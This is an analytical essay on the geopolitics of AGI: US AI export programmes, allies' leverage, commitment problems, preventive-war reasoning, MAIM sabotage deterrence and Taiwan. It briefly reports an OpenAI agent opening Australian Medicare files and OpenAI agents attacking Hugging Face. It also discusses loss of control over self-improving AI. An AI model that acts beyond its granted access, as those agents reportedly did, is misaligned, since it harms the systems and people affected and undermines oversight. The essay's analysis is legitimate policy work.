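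Companies submitted 78 applications by the end-of-June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). On 16 November, the U.S. Department of Commerce selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. American officials will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers as what the department calls a "menu". The groups get priority reviews of their export licences, introductions to foreign officials and referrals for federal financing. But they don't get contracts, as Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* points out, so their selection is weak evidence of how many countries will buy. A second route, which was due to open on 30 November, lets companies form a group around one deal and supply only the parts it requires.

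The programme is meant to win customers who might otherwise buy from China. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded aggressively in Europe and Latin America. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft and not use it to approve deals that companies would make anyway. The rules partly address this by favouring proposals where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American and Chinese technology. But Microsoft and IBM already sell almost everywhere, so it will be hard to tell which sales the programme caused.

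On the day it chose the groups, the department tightened its controls on chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes closer scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres that rent out computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 adds, in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, that exporters now need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department aims to stop Chinese companies from getting American computing power through other countries.

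A week later, the department agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar by the end of 2028. Up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies will operate there, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). The deal includes rules on physical access, remote access and checks on customers.

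These decisions fit a plan to spread American technology much better than they fit a plan to spread democracy. Qatar is a monarchy with a major American air base, while Brazil and Indonesia are democracies and Thailand is a treaty ally. The Cold War order also included many dictatorships, so this is hardly new. But it means a country could join an American AI network without adopting liberal institutions.

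A buyer's dependence on the United States varies with what it buys. If a foreign government rents a model over the internet, the American company can cut it off the same day. If it has the chips and the model's weights in its own data centre, it can probably keep running the model for years, although it would fall behind without new chips and models. A complete package is convenient for the buyer, but it combines these kinds of dependence and so gives Washington more ways to apply pressure later.

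### Who owns an "American" system?

Foreign investors already fund part of American AI. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC, Abu Dhabi's investment company MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic. Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors. Foreign shareholders would receive part of an AGI's profits, but Anthropic's share structure gives them little say over what the company does.

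Investors may still have influence while a developer needs more money. In July 2025, Dario Amodei told staff in a leaked message that Anthropic would seek investment from the Gulf, although this might enrich dictators. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The message shows that a developer whose chief executive favours an alliance of democracies will take money from governments outside it when competition is expensive. It doesn't show that an investor changed Anthropic's policies.

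A data centre abroad gives its host country another kind of power. Qatar could cut the electricity to the American-run centres or send in soldiers. The United States could respond by refusing to supply replacement chips, and the companies could move some work elsewhere. The American response would take effect more slowly than Qatar's action, but its effects would last longer.

American developers also choose who gets their most capable systems, as Anthropic does with Mythos. Caution is reasonable with a model that can find flaws in software. But if an American bank could use such a model to repair its systems and a Polish bank couldn't, the alliance would have first-class and second-class members. With an AGI, approval for access could matter as much to an ally's security as a formal treaty.

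### Why the owner might abandon its allies

An owner with overwhelming power would lose many of its reasons to compromise. If an AGI could design chip-making machines and run the factories, the United States would need ASML and TSMC less. If robots could replace soldiers, it would need fewer troops from its allies, and a much richer America would care less about access to their markets. In Ikenberry's theory, the leading power accepts limits on itself because it wants weaker states to join its order, but a country with an AGI might not need them to.

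American policy can turn against allies even without such power, as it did in 2025. Trump imposed tariffs on most American allies that year, and in January he refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member. In March, his administration stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. The cutoff was effective because Ukraine had come to rely on that intelligence.

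American sanctions also reach people through the companies they depend on. In 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after Trump imposed sanctions on him, although Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. *China won't win the AI race*, a June 2026 LessWrong post, imagines the United States using AI to automate such sanctions and impose them on anyone whose activism it dislikes. That is speculation, but most of what this would require already exists, and an AGI could make it much easier to identify targets.

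A company might support the order more or less loyally than the government would. Anthropic accepted large risks to keep its limit on mass surveillance, but that limit protected only Americans, and the contract gave people in allied countries no comparable protection.

Companies can also invoke national competition for their own purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how they promote the race with China in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay that opposed safety regulation. He may be sincere, and he may be right about China. But an ally that wants safety rules can't assume that a company lobbying in the name of the free world shares its priorities.

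### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the worst outcome "trampling", in which the United States uses an AI-enabled decisive strategic advantage to end another country's existence as a state. They worry that a rival might attack first because it believes such an advantage is possible, though they don't claim that it is. They therefore ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to trample anyone.

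The promise is hard to believe because the United States would have to keep it after becoming much stronger. Suppose it would gain *V* by dominating others and lose *m* by breaking its word. A government that wanted to dominate would keep the promise only if

*m* ≥ *V*

For an ordinary promise, *m* includes lost trade, angry voters and allies who stop cooperating. AGI could make *V* enormous while reducing *m*, since a dominant country would have less to fear from other countries' anger. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if breaking it benefited them.

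Spending money in advance to show good intentions doesn't solve this. Once the government has spent an amount *s* that it can't recover, it ends up with *V* − *s* if it tramples its rivals and −*s* if it doesn't, so it still gains *V* by breaking its word. An aggressive government would pay *s* to prevent an early attack, then wait until it was strong enough to trample its rivals.

Patell and Guest describe a second difficulty, the "type shift" problem, in which a government's intentions change. A restrained president may lose an election, or may become less restrained when domination looks easy. This complicates the claim that elections make American power safe, because voters can remove a president who promised not to bully other countries as well as one who does.

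Patell and Guest suggest combining modest measures, such as diplomacy and changes to the law, with more speculative ones if the danger of war becomes severe. The table lists five of their proposals.

| Proposal | How it would restrain the United States | An important weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model specifications | Developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that describe how their models should behave | Training may fail, and anyone with the weights can often undo it cheaply |
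| War powers | The president has to consult Congress before a first strike | A strike by machines might fall outside the law's definition of a conflict |
| Escrow | A third party holds American assets and can keep or destroy them if the promise fails | The United States might take them back by force |
| Active shields | Weapons work only in response to an attack | Either side might deceive the sensors |
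| Automatic degradation | A detected first strike disables important American assets | A false alarm could trigger it, and new systems might lack it |

The weakness in the war powers proposal is in the wording of past bills. One bill covered combat operations that involved "members of the armed forces" and lasted more than a week, so it might not cover an attack by autonomous systems, which could involve no troops and finish in an hour.

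Anthropic has already done something close to the first proposal by telling Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. This might reassure an ally a little, but a foreign government would still have to check that the Pentagon didn't have a differently trained version and that no secret data centre was running another model. Even an AGI that refused to plan an attack could help with ordinary research that later led to a weapon.

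Escrow is more promising because it would give another country real power. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The American-run data centres in Qatar would be a little like this, but Qatar relies on the United States for its defence, so it would probably hesitate to act against the chips. A convincing host would need to be more independent, which would make Washington reluctant to choose it. Patell and Guest think the United States is currently very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty.

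A rival may not need complete reassurance, though. Suppose it thinks losing its independence would be ten times as bad as fighting now, so it would prefer to fight if it put the chance of being trampled above 10%. It believes there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 40% chance that the United States would use it to trample others. The combined chance is 12%. If diplomacy and new laws lowered the last figure to 30%, the combined chance would fall to 9%, below the threshold. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why weak promises might still help when the rival also doubts that the United States will gain a decisive advantage.

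A developer might sincerely refuse to help its government dominate anyone and still frighten Beijing. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. The Chinese researchers treated the company's capabilities as an extension of American state power.

The proposals concern adversaries, but allies face much the same problem. A Western-aligned order consists largely of promises to follow common rules and defend one another. Most American allies have no nuclear weapons, so they would have fewer ways than China or Russia to resist the United States if it turned on them. They could reasonably fear that a much stronger America would stop consulting them, even if they don't fear destruction.

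### What can allies demand?

The European Union has the strongest legal powers of any American partner. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on providers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, test a model and require the provider to reduce serious risks. If necessary, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

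For a company with annual revenue of $47 billion, roughly the rate Anthropic reported in 2026, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion. The actual limit would be lower for a company growing this fast, because the Commission has to use the previous year's turnover. Exclusion from the EU market would be a bigger threat, because if the EU provided 15% of that revenue, the company would lose about $7 billion a year.

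But the Commission would also take the system away from European businesses. This would do them little harm if other companies sold something equally good. If one American company had the only AGI, European manufacturers would have to compete without it against American ones that used it. The developer might even withdraw the system first. Meta held back some of its AI models from the EU in 2024, citing uncertainty about European rules.

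Washington could retaliate as well. In August 2025, Trump threatened to impose new tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American companies, and to limit exports of American technology and chips to them. The dependence that the export programme encourages would make this threat more effective. The AI Act also excludes systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it gives Europe a say over a commercial AGI but almost none over the Pentagon's use of one.

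Australia's position is weaker. It launched an inquiry after an OpenAI agent opened files from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. An inquiry can shame a company, help victims and persuade the government to keep agents off sensitive networks. But investigators would need OpenAI's records, and probably its engineers, to find out why the agent acted as it did. Even a cooperative supplier may not be able to answer quickly, since OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. Australia, with about 27 million people, also can't threaten OpenAI with as large a loss of business as the EU could.

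Allies could gain more power by acting together. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan could slow the production of new AI chips by withholding equipment, chips, memory and materials. This would hurt their own companies badly, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts that some of their equipment contains. It would also not affect the chips already running in American data centres. The threat is therefore most useful before an owner has built enough capacity to do without these countries' supplies, and it would weaken if AGI helped the United States replace foreign suppliers.

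Many governments also want their own AI. In February 2025, the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. France has Mistral, a developer whose largest shareholder has been ASML since 2025. India subsidises chips for domestic researchers and start-ups. Swiss universities released an open model called Apertus in 2025.

These efforts are small next to American ones. The Qatar deal alone allows for as many chips as three of the planned European centres would hold. Most of the chips in the European centres will probably also come from American designers, so Europe would replace its dependence on American models with dependence on American hardware. This is still an improvement, because the American government can block future chip deliveries but can't easily switch off the chips a European company already runs.

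An ally can benefit from having its own AI system even if that system isn't the best. If it can run hospitals and government offices reasonably well, an American threat to cut the ally off becomes much less frightening. The ally might then accept a few American services it couldn't match while refusing terms it disliked. This fallback would fail if the American system improved so quickly that the domestic one became almost useless in comparison, which would do the most damage in military work.

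Allies could also threaten to buy from China. A customer can run Chinese open-weight models on its own computers without Beijing's permission. This option would help an ally resist American pressure, but using a model with its own political leanings or hidden flaws would weaken the order the ally wanted to preserve.

### Would people outside both countries be better off?

The LessWrong poster, who is neither American nor Chinese, asked what life would be like for a non-citizen under each country's AGI. Many arguments for American leadership take the answer for granted.

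Those who prefer American control point out that the United States has competing parties, independent courts and a free press. China has imprisoned Uyghurs on a vast scale and crushed the opposition in Hong Kong. One person who replied to the question argued that American politics could change direction several times during the early years of AGI, while China might keep to whatever its leaders first chose. They also noted that American researchers discuss the loss of human control much more than Chinese researchers do. If that risk is serious, AGI controlled by the country that studies it more may be safer for everybody.

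Others think the comparison is much closer. One reply was that the Chinese Communist Party would be more likely to share the wealth from AGI, because the gains from American growth have gone mainly to the rich. But Xi Jinping has warned against "welfarism" and has been reluctant to give households money even in hard times. We also can't infer from how either country treats its own poor whether it would send anything to people in Nairobi.

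*China won't win the AI race* argues that the Chinese Communist Party's obsession with control could be useful if the main danger is an AI that nobody can direct, because a party that tolerates no rival might see such a system as a threat and stop it sooner. The post also cites evidence that China puts other goals ahead of speed. It has turned down Nvidia's H200 chips to build up its own chip industry, and its courts have protected workers whom companies wanted to replace with AI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China.

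The post concedes that this evidence has other explanations. Chinese leaders may not expect AGI soon, and could speed up if they changed their minds. Officials inside companies might also hide bad news from their superiors, as Soviet officials did at Chernobyl. The qualities that would help the party restrain a rogue AI could also make it frightening in control of an obedient one, which it might use to enforce loyalty.

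*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some common objections to the CCP may be less decisive for the distant future than they seem today. But it judges outcomes mainly by people's welfare, and accepts that such a future looks considerably worse to anyone who values democracy or human rights for their own sake. Those values are a large part of why most supporters of a Western-aligned order favor it.

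How a government treats its citizens also doesn't reliably predict how it would treat foreigners. The United States is much freer than China, yet it invaded Iraq in 2003 and has bombed several countries since, while China last fought a major war in 1979. Panickssery uses this kind of record to argue that fears of China overthrowing Western governments are unfounded. He thinks it more plausible that a successful China would inspire imitation or make itself impossible to overthrow. This argument is less reassuring for Taiwan and the Philippines than for Britain, because China claims Taiwan and has rejected an international tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. China's past caution may also reflect limited power, which AGI could increase.

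Surveys give only a rough idea of what people in third countries want. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Many of the countries surveyed are EU members, which helps explain the EU's lead. The question was also about regulation, and a person could trust the EU to write rules while preferring an American company to build the system. Still, the result fits poorly with the claim that people outside China are eager for American leadership.

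Opinion in Southeast Asia is more evenly divided. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore regularly asks informed elites, including officials, academics and business people, rather than the public, which power the region should side with if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5% chose China, and a year later 52.3% chose the United States. When respondents could choose a different response to the rivalry, the most popular answer was to make the region united enough to resist pressure from both.

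## Would a state attack to stop a rival's AGI?

A state might attack if its leaders believed that a rival's AGI would soon leave them defenceless and that a strike could prevent this. American and Chinese leaders show little sign of believing this yet, and both countries have nuclear weapons, so open war over AGI looks unlikely for now. Covert sabotage would be a much smaller step, and some strategists want governments to threaten it.

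### Why a weakening state might fight early

A state launches a preventive attack to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and a pre-emptive attack to answer an assault that seems about to begin. Political scientists often explain preventive war as a commitment problem, the same problem Patell and Guest's proposals are meant to solve. A rising state can't guarantee that it won't use its future strength, so its weakening rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance.

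Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and a war would do 10 worth of damage to each. Today each would win half the time, so a war is worth 40 to either of them, and both would do better to split the prize evenly. Once one of them has AGI, its chance of winning rises to 90%. It could then expect 80 from a war and would reject any settlement that gave it less. That would leave its rival with at most 20, so the rival would rather fight now, when it can expect 40.

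The rising state would promise to keep the even split, because 50 is better than the 40 it would get from a war today. But once it has AGI, nothing would force it to keep that promise. The example leaves out what the other state would enjoy before the balance shifted, so waiting looks better if AGI is still many years away.

Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear weapons. In 1963 and 1964, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before it could test a bomb. A State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't greatly change the balance of power, and President Johnson's advisers decided against a strike a month before the first test. Israel did attack in 1981, destroying an Iraqi reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders saw a nuclear-armed Iraq as a threat to their country's survival, the target was a single site, and Iraq couldn't retaliate with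 nuclear weapons. The strike had mixed results, because Iraq then expanded its nuclear programme in secret.

### When the danger is greatest

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), applies this reasoning to AGI. Its framework has four main variables. *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders (Clark, 2025), quotes them from the published version.

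Four factors would affect whether a state attacks. The first is the expected shift in the balance of power. A large shift matters less if it happens slowly or if the weaker state can soon catch up. The second is how well the available forms of attack would work, and the third is what the attacker would lose by using them. The last is whether leaders think conflict is inevitable, because they expect either a war or intolerable demands from the rival once it is stronger. A government that trusted its rival could accept a much larger shift, which helps explain why Britain doesn't plan to bomb American data centres.

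Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first country's advantage to last. The attacker's beliefs therefore matter more than the technology's actual effects, and a government could start a war over an intelligence explosion that was never going to happen.

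A simple rule, which is only an illustration and doesn't come from their paper, shows how these variables combine. An attack pays if

*p* × *q* × *L* > *K*

*p* is the attacker's estimate of the probability that the rival will come to dominate it, *q* is the chance that the strike prevents this, *L* is the loss avoided, and *K* is what the attacker would lose by striking, including through retaliation. *L* is 100 in the table.

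| Attacker's situation | *p* | *q* | Expected gain | *K* | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts AGI's importance | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6 | 20 | No |
| Convinced, with an exposed target | 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 | 20 | Yes |
| Convinced, with a well-protected target | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 | 20 | No |
| Convinced, but expects severe retaliation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 48 | 50 | No |

Suppose an attacker expects to lose 10 from conventional retaliation and thinks nuclear war would be as bad as domination by its rival, a loss of 100. A 10% chance of nuclear war then brings its expected loss to 20, and a 40% chance brings it to 50. Forces that can survive a nuclear attack and retaliate can therefore deter even a government that is convinced it is about to lose the race.

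The rule treats an attack as either a success or a failure, but an attack might only delay the rival by a year and make it much more hostile. That delay would help a government that could use the time to catch up, but not one with no serious AI programme of its own.

Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low. They found that a state would be more likely to fight to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general.

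A state that already has AGI may be more likely to attack than one without it, even though the state without it has more to fear. The state with AGI knows that the technology works, and could use it to plan a better cyberattack or to defend itself against retaliation. Each of these makes attacking more attractive under the rule above. If an American developer reached AGI first, the more likely attacker might therefore be the United States, and its allies would have to decide whether to support a strike on a country that had only tried to catch up.

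Clark concludes that telling leaders how powerful AGI could be helps them prepare but may also make them more willing to attack. Keeping them uninformed is also dangerous, because officials who first took AGI seriously during a rival's breakthrough would have to decide what to do in a panic, without a plan or any practice in talking to the other side about it.

### How MAIM would work

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose turning the temptation to attack into a deterrent. States would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, so that nobody would try for it. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Eric Schmidt used to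 run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

They argue that a state would have a reason to interfere with a rival's superintelligence project whether it expected the project to succeed or fail. If the rival built and controlled a superintelligence, it might be able to overpower other states, perhaps by locating their nuclear submarines or stopping their missiles. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger, including its allies.

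They most want to deter what they call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. In their example, a developer makes 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which on paper equals the labour of a million researchers. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year.

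The threatened response would escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what the rival was doing. Saboteurs might then quietly degrade a training run, for instance by tampering with its code or data. If the rival persisted, open cyberattacks would follow, and eventually physical strikes on data centres. Each step is meant as a warning that a harsher one may follow, so that the rival can stop before the dispute becomes a war.

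For this to work, a government has to know when its rival is moving towards a recursion, and the rival has to know that it could be caught and stopped. Each side also has to know when the other has backed down, or the sabotage would never end. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend that states be open about their data centres and communicate clearly how they would escalate. They also want states to build AI infrastructure far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

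A satellite can find a large data centre and measure its heat, but it can't show whether the chips are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. A recursion is also unlikely to have an obvious starting date. People could gradually withdraw from the research until they approved only a few decisions a week, and outsiders would need reliable information from inside the company to see the change.

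Powerful states can spy on AI projects and probably disrupt some of them, but deterrence also requires a rival to change its plans because it fears sabotage. No developer is publicly known to have given up a training run for that reason, so Hendrycks and colleagues overstate the case when they claim that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers.

### Could anyone carry out the threat?

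Several critiques of MAIM appeared in spring 2025, including *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, and one by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded from RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) summarised and answered the critics' objections in September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

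The RAND critics doubt that either superpower could do enough damage. One of them writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced projects need enormous, expensive data centres that are hard to put underground. They add that most developers have poor security and fragile chip supply chains.

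Both sides could be right, because they have different tasks in mind. Ruining one training run might take a single well-placed insider, while ending a country's AI programme would require a war. Around 2010, the Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges without killing anyone, but Iran replaced them and carried on. Repeated sabotage of this kind might delay an AI developer by months, which would matter a great deal in a close race but very little to a country that was years behind.

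Wildeford and Delaney, like Drexel, doubt that one country could gain a decisive lead. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a short lead into a huge one. If Wildeford and Delaney are right, MAIM is mostly unnecessary, because neither side would have a good reason to risk sabotaging the other.

Abecassis worries that a recursion could take only days or weeks and be over before rivals can respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence. They also suggest setting earlier red lines if a red line at recursion proves too late. Earlier red lines would leave more time, but they would also forbid more ordinary research, and states would be less willing to accept them.

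### Would the threat deter anyone?

According to Rehman and colleagues, a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well keep going and hope to escape. We can express this as a rule too. Suppose winning the race is worth *W*, sabotage has a chance *s* of stopping the project, and being attacked causes extra damage *X* beyond the loss of the project. The threat deters the state only if

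*s* × *X* > (1 − *s*) × *W*

If *X* is zero, the threat works only if sabotage is certain to succeed. If *W* is 100 and sabotage works 60% of the time, *X* has to exceed about 67. Damaging a training run wouldn't come close to that, but destroying a country's largest data centres might.

The objection is weaker if the rival threatens to attack only over fully automated AI research. A country that avoided such research could keep its data centres and go on selling ordinary AI services, both of which it might lose in an attack. Its leaders would still have to believe that the rival would leave the ordinary business alone.

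Hendrycks and Khoja instead reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that keeps racing, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous research methods. Its refusal to negotiate would also reveal its intentions. This claim is more modest than the original, since slowing a race is much easier than deterring it. They still think that no state would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences once it expected such a strong response.

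Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need them, because states would disrupt a dangerous project before it succeeded rather than retaliate afterward. Sabotage can slow a project even if nobody knows who did it.

But they also say that a state can use an early attack to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. For the warning to work, the rival has to know that it was attacked and, ideally, who did it. Engineers who blame a failed training run on a software bug will fix the bug and start again. A government that wants to send a warning may therefore have to give up some secrecy, which makes retaliation more likely.

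The objection that intelligence may be poor is harder to answer. Rehman and colleagues warn that a state might attack too early because it overestimates its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Even so, a policy that prepares governments to attack gives them more opportunities to act on a mistake. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly to remove weapons of mass destruction that did not exist. An intelligence recursion would be harder to define and identify than those weapons.

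The critics from RAND also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja say that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the one upsetting the balance. Most international lawyers would probably side with the critics on the use of force. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model isn't an armed attack. Even lawyers who extend the right to imminent attacks generally don't extend it to a threat that might appear years later. Norms could change, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, but a Western-aligned order that accepted preventive strikes on data centres would also have to accept China or Russia using the same precedent.

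### Should data centres be easy to attack?

Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, well-protected data centres with spare capacity, so that a few strikes couldn't stop a country's progress towards AGI. This would lower *q* in the earlier rule, as in the third row of the table. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour making the AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

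MAIM requires data centres to be vulnerable to attack. If they were safe, a state could start a recursion and ignore its rivals' threats. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise states not to protect their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation.

I think protection is the better policy against a rival that might attack by mistake, and mutual vulnerability is better if a recursion would let one country dominate the rest. The transition from vulnerability to protection could be the most dangerous time. A government that saw its rival moving data centres into bunkers might infer that the rival was preparing a bid for dominance, and would know that its own chance to strike was disappearing. It might then attack before the bunkers were finished, even though they should discourage an attack once complete.

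A developer needs security to stop criminals and terrorists from stealing its model weights, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want to keep weights away from such groups. But the same security would make it harder for a foreign government to monitor or sabotage the developer. An inspection agreement might be a better way to allow monitoring than deliberately weak security, which would also help thieves.

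### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence also undermine that case. They accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

If those assumptions hold, China can see that an American project threatens its survival, and it has strong reason to stop the project before completion. After that, it would be too late, because a decisive advantage would leave China unable to deter the United States. China might also think it could contain the fighting by limiting its attack to cyber weapons or conventional missiles. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates give China reasons to worry, such as when Amodei wrote of an "eternal 1991" in which democracies kept the upper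 hand.

They identify three ways a racing state could avoid much of this danger. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but this contradicts the assumption that the rivals are well informed. The state might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale. Or its rivals might think they could win the race themselves, but then the state's own victory would be far from assured.

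A state that avoided war would still have to control its superintelligence. Those who argue for racing assume the system could defeat a superpower's armed forces, so losing control of it would be a disaster for its owner too. Katzke and Futerman also think only a very rapid jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, since rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Such a jump would leave the least time to find and correct mistakes, and competition would encourage the developer to rush.

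Success would create a third danger at home. Whoever controlled a system powerful enough to dominate other countries could probably dominate their own, so an American project meant to defend liberal democracy might end it. Even if the United States had an 80% chance of getting past each danger, and the dangers were independent, its chance of getting past all three would be only about 51%.

From this they conclude that informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to do so.

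This is a strong argument against anyone who holds both assumptions with confidence. Aschenbrenner comes close, since he expects superintelligence to be decisive and adversaries to recognise that they have lost. The argument is weaker against someone who thinks Chinese leaders don't yet grasp the importance of superintelligence. That person could say the United States should move quickly before they do. But leaders who don't think superintelligence is decisive have less reason to race for it, so the United States has much less reason to hurry.

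The best reply to the trap argument is probably that China could reach superintelligence unintentionally. Its companies might keep improving their models for commercial reasons and start recursive self-improvement before the government understood what it meant. The United States would then have a reason to stay ahead of a rival that wasn't racing. But this supports keeping a general technological lead more than it supports a crash programme that would alert everyone, and Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek such a lead without racing to superintelligence.

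### Why leaders might hold back

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) doubt that leaders would readily start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers with no experience of it are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop the rival's programme. Bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over an activity that looked harmless, because the rival could say it was curing diseases or improving office software.

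Hendrycks and Khoja have more faith in governments' foresight. They point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on foreign AI projects and that military hackers routinely prepare attacks on rivals' technology. This is persuasive evidence that a state would prepare an attack, but much weaker evidence that a president would authorise one, since armed forces plan for many wars that their leaders never choose to fight.

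Leaders' reluctance to attack could disappear quickly. Rendall and colleagues note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. In that case, the scepticism that restrains leaders today would no longer hold them back.

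Uncertainty could also lead to war even if nobody believed in an intelligence explosion. Officials can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and aircraft, so both sides might think they would win. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already disabled some of its systems. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) discusses whether the ambiguous period before AGI or the race itself is more dangerous. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could make relations more stable by bringing clarity. That might happen if both sides learned that neither was close to dominance, but if they learned that one was, the other would have a reason to attack.

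Simulations provide a little evidence about how people behave in this position. In a game about the AI race, teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025). But the game is designed to explore transformative AI, so players are primed to take it seriously, and their attacks put no real cities at risk. The results show that people readily think of attacking, but they don't show that a head of government would do it.

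### Taiwan

Taiwan is the most likely place for competition over AI to become entangled with an ordinary war, because of its chip factories and disputed status. The United States has long avoided saying whether it would fight to defend the island. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn into a war.

China could slow American AI without bombing American territory by blockading Taiwan and keeping new chips from reaching American developers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. American export controls reduce what China would lose from a blockade, because they already bar its companies from buying many of the most advanced chips made in Taiwan. But a blockade would still hurt China badly, because its manufacturers need Taiwanese chips for many other products.

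A blockade would also work slowly. American developers could keep using the chips they already had, and if a recursion had begun in an existing data centre, stopping next year's deliveries might make no difference. A blockade therefore makes more sense as an early measure against a rival still building its computing capacity than as a last-minute attempt to stop a superintelligence.

Washington might not know why China had begun the blockade. If China wanted control of Taiwan, a compromise over AI wouldn't end the crisis. If it mainly feared American superintelligence, an agreement to limit automated AI research might help, but American officials could easily mistake the request for a pretext. China might have both motives, and its leaders might disagree about which mattered more.

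Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, so that a war over Taiwan wouldn't cut off its supply. New factories would eventually make a blockade of Taiwan less effective at slowing American AI. They would also give the United States one less reason to defend Taiwan. Until the factories were finished, Chinese leaders who feared an American AGI would know that a blockade would do less to slow it each year they waited.

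## Could AGI make nuclear war more likely?

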